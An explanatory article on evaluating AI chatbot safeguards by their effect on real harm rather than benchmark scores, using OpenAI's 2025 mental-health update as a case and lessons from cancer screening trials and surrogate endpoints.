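# Judging deployed AI safeguards by real-world harm instead of benchmark scores

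## What a safeguard does, and what can be measured about it

An AI safeguard is any measure that a company adds to a deployed AI system, such as a chatbot or an image generator, to reduce harm. Companies usually judge a safeguard by sending the system a set of risky prompts and counting how often it responds acceptably. These counts are quick to produce and give some information about how the system behaves. But a safeguard is meant to keep people from being hurt or cheated, and a better test score does not guarantee that fewer people are. Cancer screening had the same problem decades ago, when early signs of success improved while deaths did not change. To judge a safeguard by its effect on harm, an evaluator has to identify the steps that link a better test score to less injury or loss, and check which of those steps have evidence behind them.

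### The main kinds of safeguard

Some safeguards are built into the model, such as trained refusals, where the developer trains the model to decline certain requests or answer them more safely. For instance, OpenAI's ChatGPT refuses explicit sexual roleplay with teenagers. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* found in October 2026 that this refusal held up in testing, but rated the product as a whole an unacceptable risk.

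Other safeguards operate outside the model. A classifier is a program that sorts messages or conversations into categories so that the system can treat them differently. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, which requires identifying those conversations first. An account ban acts on the user rather than the answer. For example, a company that catches a hacking group using its model can close the group's accounts.

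An age gate changes what users get based on their age. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) that it automatically gives a version with stronger protections to anyone who states an age between 13 and 17 or whom its software estimates to be under 18. That version also reminds users to take a break after 90 minutes of use within three hours, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026).

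A crisis alert notifies someone other than the user. Parents who have linked their account to their child's can be notified when OpenAI's systems detect acute distress. Another ChatGPT feature lets users name a trusted person for the chatbot to contact, but Chatterjee (2026) reported in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* that someone in crisis may struggle to set it up. A safeguard like that protects only people who have found it and turned it on.

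### Four links from test score to harm

Take a chatbot that should steer suicidal users towards help. Between the developer's test and a life saved lie four links:

1. Score on a benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts or tasks with a fixed scoring rule. Here the score might be the share of test conversations in which the chatbot offers a crisis line.
2. Behaviour on real traffic. This is how often the chatbot does the same with actual users, who may ramble, hint, or talk for hours.
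3. What the user then does. The user may call the line, ignore it, or carry on the same conversation with a different chatbot.
4. The harm that follows. The user attempts suicide or does not.

An outcome endpoint is a harm that matters in itself, counted in people or property, such as an injury, a sum of money lost or an abusive image published. It comes at the end of the chain. A proxy endpoint is a measure that evaluators use in place of an outcome because they can get it sooner or more easily. Medical researchers call this a surrogate endpoint. Benchmark scores, behaviour on real traffic and users' reactions are normally proxies. The earlier a proxy is in the chain, the more an evaluator has to assume about the steps after it.

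A few harms follow more directly from what a system produces. A sexual image of a child is harmful whatever anyone does with it afterwards, so the number of such images a system actually produces comes close to measuring the harm. The number of phishing emails is a much poorer measure, because most recipients will delete them.

*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar division, using misinformation as its example. An evaluator can check whether a statement is accurate from the model's output alone, but must study users to learn whether people believe it, and the wider system to learn how it spreads. Most published work has stayed at the first level. The paper cites a count in which fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations up to December 2023 considered how people interact with the system. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*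 (2026) proposes to go further by measuring uplift, which is how much an AI system raises a person's ability to do a harmful task beyond what other tools already allow.

Measures of user behaviour exist, but they need a comparison. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that teenagers took a break or ended the chat within five minutes of a break reminder in nearly half of the conversations where one appeared. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) said the figure was meant to show that the company's measures were working. But a teenager who has been typing for an hour and a half may well be about to stop anyway. Without the same figure for similar conversations that had no reminder, we can't tell whether the reminder had a large effect or none.

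A real improvement in a chatbot's answers can have a much smaller effect on harm. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten suicide attempts among its users would not have happened without a bad answer. A safeguard that removes 65% of bad answers, including 65% of those that lead to attempts, would then prevent 6.5% of attempts. If only one attempt in a hundred depended on a bad answer, the same safeguard would prevent 0.65%. The effect could also be larger if good answers lead people to seek help they would not otherwise have sought. An evaluator cannot determine which of these situations is real by measuring the answers alone.

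### A worked case: OpenAI's October 2025 update

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, a version of GPT-5, to respond better to people in mental distress. More than 170 clinicians helped, some by writing ideal responses and others by rating what the models produced. On October 27 the company published results for three areas: psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. It had written a detailed guide to desired and undesired behaviour for each area, and it measured in three ways how far the model's responses departed from the desired behaviour.

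| Measure | Compared with | Psychosis and mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated fall in undesired responses, production traffic | GPT-5 of August 15 | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired responses, clinicians' ratings | GPT-4o | 39% (677 responses) | 52% (630) | 42% (507) |
| Share compliant on the automated test | GPT-5 of August 15 | 27% → 92% | 77% → 91% | 50% → 97% |
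| The same test, as a fall in failures | GPT-5 of August 15 | 89% | 61% | 94% |

The last row is calculated from the row above it. For psychosis and mania, failures fell from 73% of test conversations to 8%, a drop of 89%. The model's improvement with people who may be psychotic is therefore 39%, 65% or 89%, depending on the measure.

Part of the spread comes from different baselines. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model, while the other two measures used the GPT-5 of August as the baseline. Against the August model, the clinicians would have found a smaller gain if that model was better than GPT-4o, or a larger one if it was worse. The 39% therefore cannot be used to check the 65%.

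The conversations differed too. The production figure is an estimate for challenging conversations with real users. The automated test consists of more than 1,000 conversations that OpenAI chose because they were likely to draw out bad responses. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built the test around cases its existing models were not yet handling well, then ran the August model on it retrospectively. That is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it favors the new model, because cases that the old models handled well and the new one gets wrong were less likely to enter the test. OpenAI warned that error rates on the test are not representative of average traffic, so the 27% does not mean that the August model failed three in four users in a crisis.

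The results also depend on who decides that a response is bad. Another AI model graded the automated test. The clinicians agreed with each other on whether a response was desirable or undesirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

OpenAI also estimated that in a given week, about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The groups overlap. Based on the 800 million weekly users at the time, WIRED's *OpenAI Says Hundreds of Thousands of ChatGPT Users May Show Signs* (2025) calculated that the first group was around 560,000 people and each of the others 1.2 million. These are counts of people whose messages contained certain signs, not diagnoses or counts of people the chatbot harmed.

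All of this evidence concerns the first two links of the chain. OpenAI published nothing about what happened to users after the conversation, such as whether they called a helpline, told a friend, went into hospital or hurt themselves. Johannes Heidecke, who led safety systems at the company, told WIRED that "hopefully" more people in an emergency might now reach professional help, or reach it earlier. WIRED noted that there was no way to know whether users would seek help faster.

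Later work has strengthened the evidence about the models' answers. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce published an independent evaluation of 77 model variants from several developers, using more than 50,000 simulated conversations. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o and two other older models. A month later, OpenAI released an open benchmark (*Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026) that more than 80 mental health experts had helped to develop and that covers everyday conversations as well as emergencies. Chatbots now almost certainly answer people in obvious crisis better than they did in 2024, but neither project set out to measure how much less harm those people come to.

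### Why the model is only part of the answer

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay for their newsletter AI Snake Oil, that harm does not follow directly from what a model writes. Their main example is phishing. A phishing email may tell its reader that a project deadline is close and ask them to open an attachment. Only the attachment is malicious, and the model has no access to it, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Whether the email does damage depends on the sender's intentions and the recipient's spam filter. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse should mostly sit outside the model, and that, with few exceptions, a safety question is meaningful only once a setting is specified.

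The essay drew a reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, which accepted many of its points but objected to its blanket claim on the grounds that some interventions make sense at the level of the model and others belong elsewhere. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor do not call model training useless and make an exception for material such as child abuse images. They also limit their argument mainly to misuse, and agree that studying models makes sense for the separate problem of people harmed by relying on a chatbot's bad advice.

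A conversation about suicide looks more like that second problem than like phishing, but *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran et al., 2025) suggests that the setting still matters there. The researchers collected answers to health and finance questions from three leading models and had an AI judge rate each answer's safety from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for a user with a specific profile. Healthcare and finance professionals wrote the profiles, at low, medium and high vulnerability. The same answers fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users, and scored 5 to 6 for users of low vulnerability. Adding the personal details that real people said they would mention in a prompt did not close the gap.

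The two-point drop is a rough indication, because the researchers had not formally validated the judge model's ratings against human experts and nobody acted on the advice. Its direction is still believable, which means that a company's harm count can rise without any change to its model because more vulnerable people have started using it, or fall because an age gate keeps some of them away. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that even a model's rate of bad answers depends partly on how testers elicit, sample and score the answers, and on which threat they have in mind.

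### Why developers rely on proxies

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour, and comparisons of tests with real use support this to differing degrees. Developers know this but still use benchmarks as proxies, mostly for good reasons.

One reason to use benchmarks is speed. A developer has to decide whether to release a model before any user has tried it, and benchmark scores are among the few pieces of evidence available then. Weidinger and colleagues add that early testing allows cheaper and more thorough fixes. Even the production figures for the October 2025 update came out 24 days after the launch, and a study of suicide attempts or hospital admissions would have taken far longer.

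Cost is another reason to use benchmarks. Running HELM, Stanford University's large collection of benchmarks, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models, plus 20,000 hours of processor time for the open ones. That is expensive for a test, but a developer can repeat it on each new model without recruiting participants. Researchers who follow people have to find them, get their consent and stay in touch with them for months.

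Privacy is a harder obstacle because more money would not remove it. To learn what happened to a user, a company would have to read intimate conversations and connect them to the person's life outside the product. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to review, and one reviewer who felt as if she read people's diaries for a living. Testing with simulated users avoids this problem. It also avoids using real people in crisis as test subjects, which is one of Transluce's stated reasons for the approach.

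The events are also rare. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about one. Even an accurate automatic detector would produce mostly false alarms. If 0.07% of a million users show such signs, that is 700 people. A detector that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would find 693 of the 700, but it would also flag 9,993 other users, so only about one flag in fifteen would be right. OpenAI gave this problem as a reason to supplement real-world measurements with tests that consist entirely of hard cases. Suicide attempts and hospital admissions are even rarer than the conversations that may precede them, and the company cannot see them.

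## What cancer screening taught about early signs of success

Cancer researchers faced these obstacles long before AI companies did. Screening means testing people who have no symptoms, in the hope that earlier treatment will save some of them. Most of them would never have died of the cancer being tested for, and any deaths the test prevents would have happened years later. Doctors therefore came to judge screening by results that arrive sooner, such as how many cancers a test finds, how early it finds them and how long patients live after diagnosis. All of these measures can improve without any reduction in the number of deaths.

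### How survival can rise when nobody lives longer

Five-year survival is the share of patients still alive five years after diagnosis. The US National Cancer Institute's *Crunching Numbers* gives the example of a man who sees his doctor at 67 with a cough and weight loss, learns that he has lung cancer, and dies at 70. For a group of patients like him, five-year survival is 0%. If screening had found the cancer when he was 60 and he had still died at 70, five-year survival for the group would be 100%, although nobody would have lived longer. This apparent gain, which comes from diagnosing the cancer earlier without delaying death, is called lead-time bias.

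Length bias is the tendency of periodic checks to find slow cancers more often than fast ones. Suppose people take an accurate test once a year. The test will always catch a slow tumour that is detectable for two years before it causes symptoms. It has only a one-in-four chance of catching a fast tumour that is detectable for three months before symptoms. If the two kinds were equally common, four in five cancers found by the test would be slow. Slow cancers kill fewer people, so patients diagnosed through screening would do better than other patients even if early treatment helped no one.

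Unlike a false positive, overdiagnosis detects a real cancer, but one that would never have caused harm. In the National Cancer Institute's example, 1,000 people have cancers that will progress, and 400 of them are alive after five years, a survival rate of 40%. Screening then finds another 2,000 people with harmless cancers, all of whom survive. The survival rate rises to 80% (2,400 of 3,000), although the number of deaths is still 600. The extra patients have also gone through treatment that could only hurt them, and many will believe the test saved their lives because neither they nor their doctors can tell which cancers were harmless.

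Doctors often miss these problems. In a survey of 412 American primary care doctors about two hypothetical tests, 76% wrongly thought that better five-year survival proves a test saves lives, while 81% correctly thought that lower mortality does. They were three times as likely to recommend the test with better survival figures as the one with evidence of fewer deaths.

### Screening that found more cancer without preventing deaths

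In the Mayo Lung Project, which began in 1971, researchers randomly assigned 9,211 male smokers to either usual care or a chest X-ray and sputum test every four months for six years. Doctors found 206 lung cancers in the screened group and 160 in the usual-care group. Five-year survival was about twice as high among the screened patients. But 122 men in the screened group died of lung cancer, compared with 115 in the usual-care group.

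One measure of cancer stage also looked encouraging. Stage describes how far a cancer has spread, from I (small and confined to one place) to IV (present in distant parts of the body). *Late-Stage Outcomes as Surrogates for Mortality in Cancer Screening Trials* (Rebolj, Brentnall and colleagues, 2025), a review of 57 trials, reports that the share of cancers at a late stage was 24% lower in the Mayo trial's screened group, but the rate of late-stage cancer was only 2% lower. Screening had mostly added early cancers to the total, which made the late ones a smaller share of it. If these extra cancers would have come to light anyway, the other group should have caught up after screening stopped. Marcus and colleagues reported in 2006 that it had not. By 1999 there had been 585 lung cancers in the screened group and 500 in the other, which suggests that doctors had overdiagnosed many of the extra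 cases.

Neuroblastoma, a cancer of immature nerve cells, mainly affects small children. Most of these tumours release substances that can be detected in urine, and Japan began testing babies nationally in the 1980s. Babies whose tumours were found this way had excellent survival rates. *Neuroblastoma Screening at One Year of Age* (Schilling et al., 2002) compared about 1.5 million screened German children with 2.1 million in states that did not offer the test. Screening found 149 tumours, but the screened and comparison groups had similar rates of stage 4 disease (3.7 and 3.8 per 100,000) and death (1.3 and 1.2 per 100,000). A Canadian study of screening in Quebec, published the same year, also found no fall in deaths. Neither study was randomised, but their results agreed and had a biological explanation, since many neuroblastomas in infants shrink without treatment. Some babies had undergone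 surgery or chemotherapy for tumours that would have gone away by themselves. Japan halted its programme soon afterwards.

South Korea began a national cancer screening programme in 1999. It did not cover thyroid cancer, but many clinics added a thyroid ultrasound for a small fee. In *Korea's Thyroid-Cancer "Epidemic"* (2014), Ahn, Kim and Welch reported that the rate of thyroid cancer diagnoses was 15 times as high in 2011 as in 1993, while the death rate had stayed flat. Surgeons operated on nearly all of these patients, most of whom then needed hormone tablets for life. South Korea never ran a trial of thyroid screening, and national statistics are weaker evidence because something else could have raised deaths while screening lowered them. But to keep the death rate flat, the two effects would have had to cancel almost exactly for nearly two decades.

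The UK Collaborative Trial of Ovarian Cancer Screening (UKCTOCS) is a harder case because its early results were promising for deaths as well as for cancer stage. Between 2001 and 2005, researchers randomly assigned more than 200,000 women to yearly blood tests with follow-up ultrasound, yearly ultrasound alone, or no screening. After about 11 years, late-stage cancers were 17% less common in the blood-test group than in the unscreened group. The death rate from ovarian cancer was 15% lower, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 30% lower to 3% higher.

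The researchers had reason to keep counting deaths, because any benefit from screening takes time to appear. In a large Swedish mammography trial, deaths began to fall after about four years, according to *UKCTOCS update*. Menon and colleagues published the final UKCTOCS result in 2021, after a median follow-up of 16 years. Compared with unscreened women, those in the blood-test group had 47% more stage I cancers and about 25% fewer stage IV cancers. But 0.6% of the women in every group had died of ovarian cancer, and the small differences between groups were well within what chance could produce. Overdiagnosis does not explain this, since doctors had found ovarian cancer in 1.0% of each group. Screening found some cancers earlier, but earlier treatment did not save enough women to detectably lower the death rate.

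### Screening that did save lives

Randomised trials have also shown that early detection works for some cancers. The US National Lung Screening Trial (NLST) assigned 53,454 heavy smokers to either low-dose CT scans, which can show smaller tumours, or chest X-rays. After about seven years, 1.3% of the CT group had died of lung cancer, compared with 1.7% of the X-ray group, a reduction of roughly 20%. The difference is small next to a jump in survival from 40% to 80%, but it represents deaths prevented, whereas survival rates can jump that much without preventing any deaths.

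Prostate screening took longer to judge. The European Randomized Study of Screening for Prostate Cancer (ERSPC) invited men aged 55 to 69 for repeated blood tests for PSA, a protein that often rises with prostate cancer, and compared them with men it did not invite. Roobol and colleagues published its 23-year results, covering about 162,000 men, in October 2025. Deaths from prostate cancer were 13% lower in the invited group, which meant one death prevented for every 456 men invited. The relative reduction had been larger after about 11 years, at 21%, but the absolute benefit had roughly doubled since then, from about one death prevented per 1,000 men invited to 2.2. Doctors had also diagnosed 27 more prostate cancers per 1,000 men in the invited group, or about 12 extra diagnoses for each death prevented. Whether screening is worthwhile depends on how a man weighs a small chance of avoiding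 death from cancer against a larger chance of unnecessary treatment.

### Whether cancer stage can stand in for deaths

Screening trials that measure deaths are slow and expensive. *The National Health Service–Galleri multicancer screening trial* lists five that each took at least 15 years to publish their effect on deaths. By then, the test may be out of date. Researchers have therefore looked for a faster measure. The leading candidate is stage shift, in which screening moves diagnoses from late stages to early ones.

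Stage at diagnosis is a sensible early sign of success because patients with early cancers usually live longer, even allowing for lead time. But finding a cancer earlier does not always prevent a death. IARC's *Cancer Screening metrics* (2024) explains that some cancers kill at the same time no matter when doctors find them, because no treatment works well at any stage. Others are curable even when doctors find them late, so earlier treatment may be easier on patients who would have survived anyway.

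In 2024, Feng and colleagues at the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, compared the effects of screening on late-stage cancer and on deaths across 41 randomised trials. The two effects were closely correlated for lung and ovarian cancer, less directly related for breast cancer, and only weakly related for bowel and prostate cancer. The researchers estimated that each extra 10-point reduction in late-stage cancer went with a further 7.5-point reduction in deaths for lung cancer, but only 2.8 points for breast cancer. IARC concluded that results on cancer stage cannot establish whether a test for many cancers at once reduces deaths, since the relationship may differ for each cancer.

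Rebolj and colleagues were more hopeful. Across their 57 trials, the correlation between the two effects was 0.69, where 1 is perfect, and it reached 0.91 for lung cancer. Individual trials still varied a good deal. The table gives some of their figures as ratios of the group with more screening to the comparison group, so 0.80 means 20% lower with more screening.

| Trial | Share of cancers at a late stage | Rate of late-stage cancer | Deaths from the cancer (95% confidence interval) |
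|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo Lung Project | 0.76 | 0.98 | 1.06 (0.82–1.36) |
| NLST, lung | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.84 (0.75–0.95) |
| UKCTOCS, blood-test group at about 11 years | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.85 (0.70–1.03) |
| Shanghai, liver | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.63 (0.41–0.98) |
| Qidong, liver | 0.48 | 0.54 | 1.01 (0.81–1.29) |

The share of late-stage cancers fell by about as much in the Mayo trial, where deaths did not fall, as in NLST, where they did. The rate of late-stage cancers correctly separates those two trials, but it fails with the two Chinese liver trials, where screening almost halved late-stage cancer in both but deaths fell only in Shanghai. The confidence intervals for deaths overlap, so chance may explain part of that difference. The UKCTOCS row also makes stage look like a better measure than it is, because the review used deaths at 11 years. The final counts give a ratio for deaths of about 0.96.

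Correlation may be the wrong test of whether a drop in late-stage cancer is a good proxy for fewer deaths. In *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint*, Sasieni, Brentnall and Duffy (2026) simulated screening trials in which screening affected deaths entirely through its effect on cancer stage, and others in which it reduced late-stage cancer but prevented no deaths. The correlations were 0.61 and 0.41, respectively. With so few real trials, that difference is too small to distinguish a good proxy from a useless one.

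### NHS-Galleri and the dispute over its results

NHS-Galleri is the largest trial so far of whether a single blood test can help find many types of cancer at an earlier stage. The Galleri test, sold by the US company GRAIL, looks for chemical patterns on fragments of DNA that tumours shed into the blood. GRAIL funded the trial and shared responsibility for running and analysing it. Researchers in England took blood once a year, up to three times, from about 142,000 people aged 50 to 77. They tested the samples from a randomly chosen half of the participants and stored the samples from the other half. At first neither participants nor staff knew who was in which group, and nurses contacted only the people with a positive result.

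The main measure was the combined rate of stage III and IV cancers across 12 types that cause more than 60% of cancer deaths. The researchers chose the rate because overdiagnosis alone could increase the number of early diagnoses and lower the share of late ones. They expected the rate to fall by about 20%. *Clinical Significance of a Multicancer Screening Trial With Stage-Based End Points* (Gogebakan, Lange and colleagues, 2025), an independent modeling study published before the results, estimated a possible reduction of 6% to 23%.

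*Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis* (Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues, September 2026) reported no fall in stage III and IV cancers of these types. In the tested group, 706 people had one, compared with 688 in the control group. The rate ratio was 1.03 (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.14). A small benefit remains possible, but the data do not fit the 20% reduction that the researchers had hoped for.

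Stage IV cancers on their own were 14% less common in the tested group (rate ratio 0.86, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.00). But the tested group had 360 stage III cancers, compared with 287 in the control group, which more than offset the reduction. Both sides of the dispute accept these numbers but disagree about what the extra stage III cancers are.

In LabMedica's *GRAIL Presents Full Results from NHS-Galleri Trial at ASCO 2026* (2026), GRAIL's chief scientific officer, Harpal Kumar, argued that some of these patients would otherwise have reached stage IV before diagnosis, and that others have counterparts in the control group whose cancers nobody has found yet. If he is right, the control group's late-stage count will catch up. The results by year fit this explanation. Stage III and IV cancers were 19% more common in the tested group in the first round, when the test picked up cancers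 that had built up over years. They were 5% less common in the second round and 12% less common in the third. But the confidence interval for each round includes no effect, and the researchers decided to make the second-round comparison only after seeing the data.

Critics object to relying on favourable results from a trial that missed its main target. Richard Houlston of the Institute of Cancer Research said in Pulse Today's *Blood test to detect 50 types of cancer fails* that such findings are "hypothesis-generating, not proof of benefit", and that stage shift may be an unreliable guide to whether patients benefit. *Grail multicancer early detection test did not significantly reduce Stage III* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) quotes an editorial in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which published the results, as giving an "unambiguous" no to population-wide screening on this evidence.

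Kumar's explanation can at least be tested. The NHS-Galleri team plans to repeat the stage analysis with 12 more months of data, and if the extra stage III cancers were only found early, that excess should shrink. But even a lasting fall in stage IV cancer would not show that screening reduces deaths, because UKCTOCS found a larger fall in stage IV ovarian cancer and no clear fall in deaths. Galleri might do better because it also looks for lung cancer, where stage has tracked deaths well. The researchers will analyse deaths three and six years after the last trial visit, but the trial is too small to detect a modest reduction reliably.

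Regulators may act on early signs of success. In September 2026, outside advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) voted 10 to 0 that the Galleri cancer blood test is safe, 6 to 4 that it is effective, and 7 to 2, with one abstention, that its benefits outweigh its risks, according to GRAIL's *FDA Panel Backs Galleri Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test* (2026). But ABC News' *FDA panel endorses first-of-a-kind cancer blood test from Grail* (2026) reported that the panel objected to the phrase "early detection", and that one member who voted in favour called his yes "a hopeful rather than an accurate one". The FDA does not have to follow the panel's advice.

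The McGill Office for Science and Society's *This Blood Test Screens for Cancer. Should You Vote for It?* sets out the case for adopting the test before it is proven: if it works, people will die while researchers wait for proof, and the technology may be obsolete when the proof arrives. But if it doesn't work, a health service will have spent billions and sent healthy people for scans and biopsies. In the NHS-Galleri trial, doctors found no cancer after nearly half of the 1,801 positive tests.

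### How much overdiagnosis there is

Doctors diagnosed cancer in 3,637 people in NHS-Galleri's tested group and 3,400 in the control group. The extra 237 could be people whose cancer would have caused symptoms later, or people who would never have known about it. The researchers say they cannot yet tell, although they think early detection is the likelier explanation. They point to studies in which patients with a positive test survived about as long as the average patient with the same cancer. If the test mostly picked out harmless cancers, those patients should have lived longer than average.

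This uncertainty affects the whole field because nobody can observe overdiagnosis in a single patient. A doctor would have to find a cancer, leave it untreated and wait to see whether the patient died of something else first. Researchers have to estimate overdiagnosis from groups of people, and they disagree about how.

The simpler method, excess incidence, subtracts the number of cancers diagnosed without screening from the number diagnosed with it. The result depends on how long researchers keep counting after screening ends. Suppose doctors have found 300 cancers in a screened group and 200 in an equally large control group when screening ends. Several years later, the totals are 350 and 320. Most of the original excess of 100 was early diagnosis, and only the remaining 30 looks like overdiagnosis. A researcher who stopped counting when screening ended would have overstated overdiagnosis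 more than threefold. The denominator also matters, because 30 is 10% of the cancers diagnosed in the screened group during screening but less than 9% of that group's final total.

Ruth Etzioni and Roman Gulati, who study cancer statistics at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center, argued in The Cancer Letter's *Estimating overdiagnosis is hard* that mistakes like this had inflated many published estimates and led to alarming headlines. Estimates from national statistics are also uncertain because nobody knows how many cancers doctors would have found in the same population without screening. Etzioni and Gulati defend a second method, lead-time modelling. It estimates how much earlier screening finds cancers, then uses death rates from other causes to work out how many patients would have died before their cancer caused symptoms. Critics distrust the assumptions in these models, many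 of which have no separate category for cancers that never progress. Etzioni and Gulati reply that a model can treat such a cancer as one with a very long lead time, and that good studies test several sets of assumptions. Both sides agree that the best evidence comes from a trial that stops screening and then keeps counting cancers for long enough.

Estimates of overdiagnosis can vary widely with the method used. The National Cancer Institute cites estimates that 19% of breast cancers and 20% to 50% of prostate cancers found by screening are overdiagnosed. In South Korea, thyroid cancer diagnoses rose so much that any reasonable method would have found overdiagnosis. For most screening programmes, overdiagnosis clearly occurs, but its extent is uncertain enough to affect whether the programme seems worthwhile.

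### Counting deaths from randomisation

These disputes led to a rule that researchers should randomly assign people to screening or usual care, then compare deaths from the cancer among everyone in each group, counting from the day of randomisation. The National Cancer Institute says a randomised trial showing fewer cancer deaths is the only reliable way to know whether a screening test reduces them.

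Each part of the rule deals with a particular problem. The clock starts on the same day for everyone, so an earlier diagnosis cannot make anyone appear to live longer. The man who dies at 70 counts as one death at 70 whether doctors find his cancer at 60 or 67. The denominator is everyone in the group, not only the patients, so 2,000 harmless cancers do not dilute the death rate. If each group had 100,000 people, 600 deaths would be 0.6% in both. The rule also removes length bias, because the screened group's deaths include those from fast cancers that appear between tests. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, apart from chance. People who turn up for screening tend to be healthier than people who don't, so researchers keep the groups alike by counting people who skip their tests in their assigned group.

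Researchers still have to decide which deaths to count. Counting deaths from any cause includes people killed by the follow-up tests or treatment, and avoids arguments about what someone died of. But one cancer causes so few of all deaths that random variation in the total hides the effect of screening for it. *The Benefits and Harms of Screening for Prostate Cancer in Adults*, a 2026 review, combined ERSPC with a British trial and estimated 2.37 more deaths from any cause per 1,000 men invited, with a confidence interval from 4.74 fewer to 11.85 more. With a range that wide, researchers could not detect a real benefit of 2.2 fewer prostate cancer deaths per 1,000.

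In *Noncancer-Related Mortality in Randomized Clinical Trials*, Lei, Deng and colleagues (2025) recommend counting deaths from the target cancer separately from deaths from other causes. Across 17 trials with 1.3 million participants, they found that deaths from causes other than cancer were 0.2% higher with screening, a difference that chance could easily explain. A particular screening test could still cause serious harm, but a separate count gives researchers a better chance of noticing it.

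## Checking whether a proxy can stand in for harm

Few researchers can wait 15 years to count deaths, so most of medicine relies on quicker measures, some of which have been dangerously misleading. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with many extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats. Doctors assumed that fewer extra beats would mean fewer deaths, and came to prescribe drugs of this class to hundreds of thousands of patients a year.

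The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether two drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats, the proxy, also prevented deaths among heart attack survivors. Researchers randomly assigned 1,498 patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress to one of the drugs or a placebo. After an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch. The risk of death was about 2.4 times as high on the drugs, even though they had suppressed the extra beats in these patients. Deaths from irregular heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, numbered 43 on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

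### How a good predictor can mislead

The statisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets made CAST a standard cautionary example. Their article *Surrogate end points in clinical trials* (1996) is the source of the line "a correlate does not a surrogate make". A later guide, *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, 2020), explains how a proxy can correlate with an outcome and still lead to the wrong conclusion about a treatment.

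The proxy may predict harm without being part of what causes it. Suppose suicidal users come to more harm after conversations in which a chatbot never mentions a crisis line. The reason could be that the chatbot tends to lose track in very long conversations, and people in the worst state have the longest ones. Adding the phone number would then improve the score without helping anyone.

A proxy may also cover only one of several ways harm can happen. A chatbot could harm a suicidal user by describing a method, or by taking the place of friends who would have noticed that something was wrong. A test that counts descriptions of methods misses the effect on friendships, even if the count is accurate.

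The treatment can also have effects that the proxy does not measure. This is the most likely explanation for CAST, although researchers could not explain at the time how the drugs caused the extra deaths. Safeguards can have side effects too. For example, a refusal may make a user feel rejected or send them to a product with no safeguards.

### Testing a proxy within one study

Statisticians have tried to turn these warnings into tests. Write Z for whether a person received the treatment, S for the proxy and T for the outcome. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed criteria for a valid proxy, which Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, set out in full. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, they come down to this:

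- P(T | S) ≠ P(T). People with different values of the proxy have different risks of the outcome.
- P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S). Among people with the same value of the proxy, those who got the treatment and those who didn't have the same risk.
- The treatment changes the proxy in a way that changes the average risk.

The equation in the middle is the demanding part because it rules out any effect of the treatment that bypasses the proxy. It is also hard to confirm, because failing to find a difference between two risks does not prove that they are equal. A small study will usually fail to find a difference, so a proxy can pass simply because the study was too small. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a reporting guideline, describes the criteria as conceptually important but "of limited usefulness in practice".

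Another approach is to estimate how much of the treatment's effect the proxy accounts for. *Assessing Surrogate Heterogeneity in Real World Data Using Meta-Learners* (2025) gives the formula for the proportion of treatment effect explained:

R = 1 − (Δ_S ÷ Δ)

Here Δ is the treatment's total effect on the outcome, and Δ_S is the effect that remains after adjusting for the change in the proxy. If a safeguard prevents 10 injuries per 100,000 users, and the remaining effect is 4 prevented injuries, the proportion explained is 60%. A perfect proxy would score 100%. A score above 100% is a bad sign, because it means the safeguard does some harm that the proxy misses. For example, if the remaining effect is 2 extra injuries, the proportion explained is 120%.

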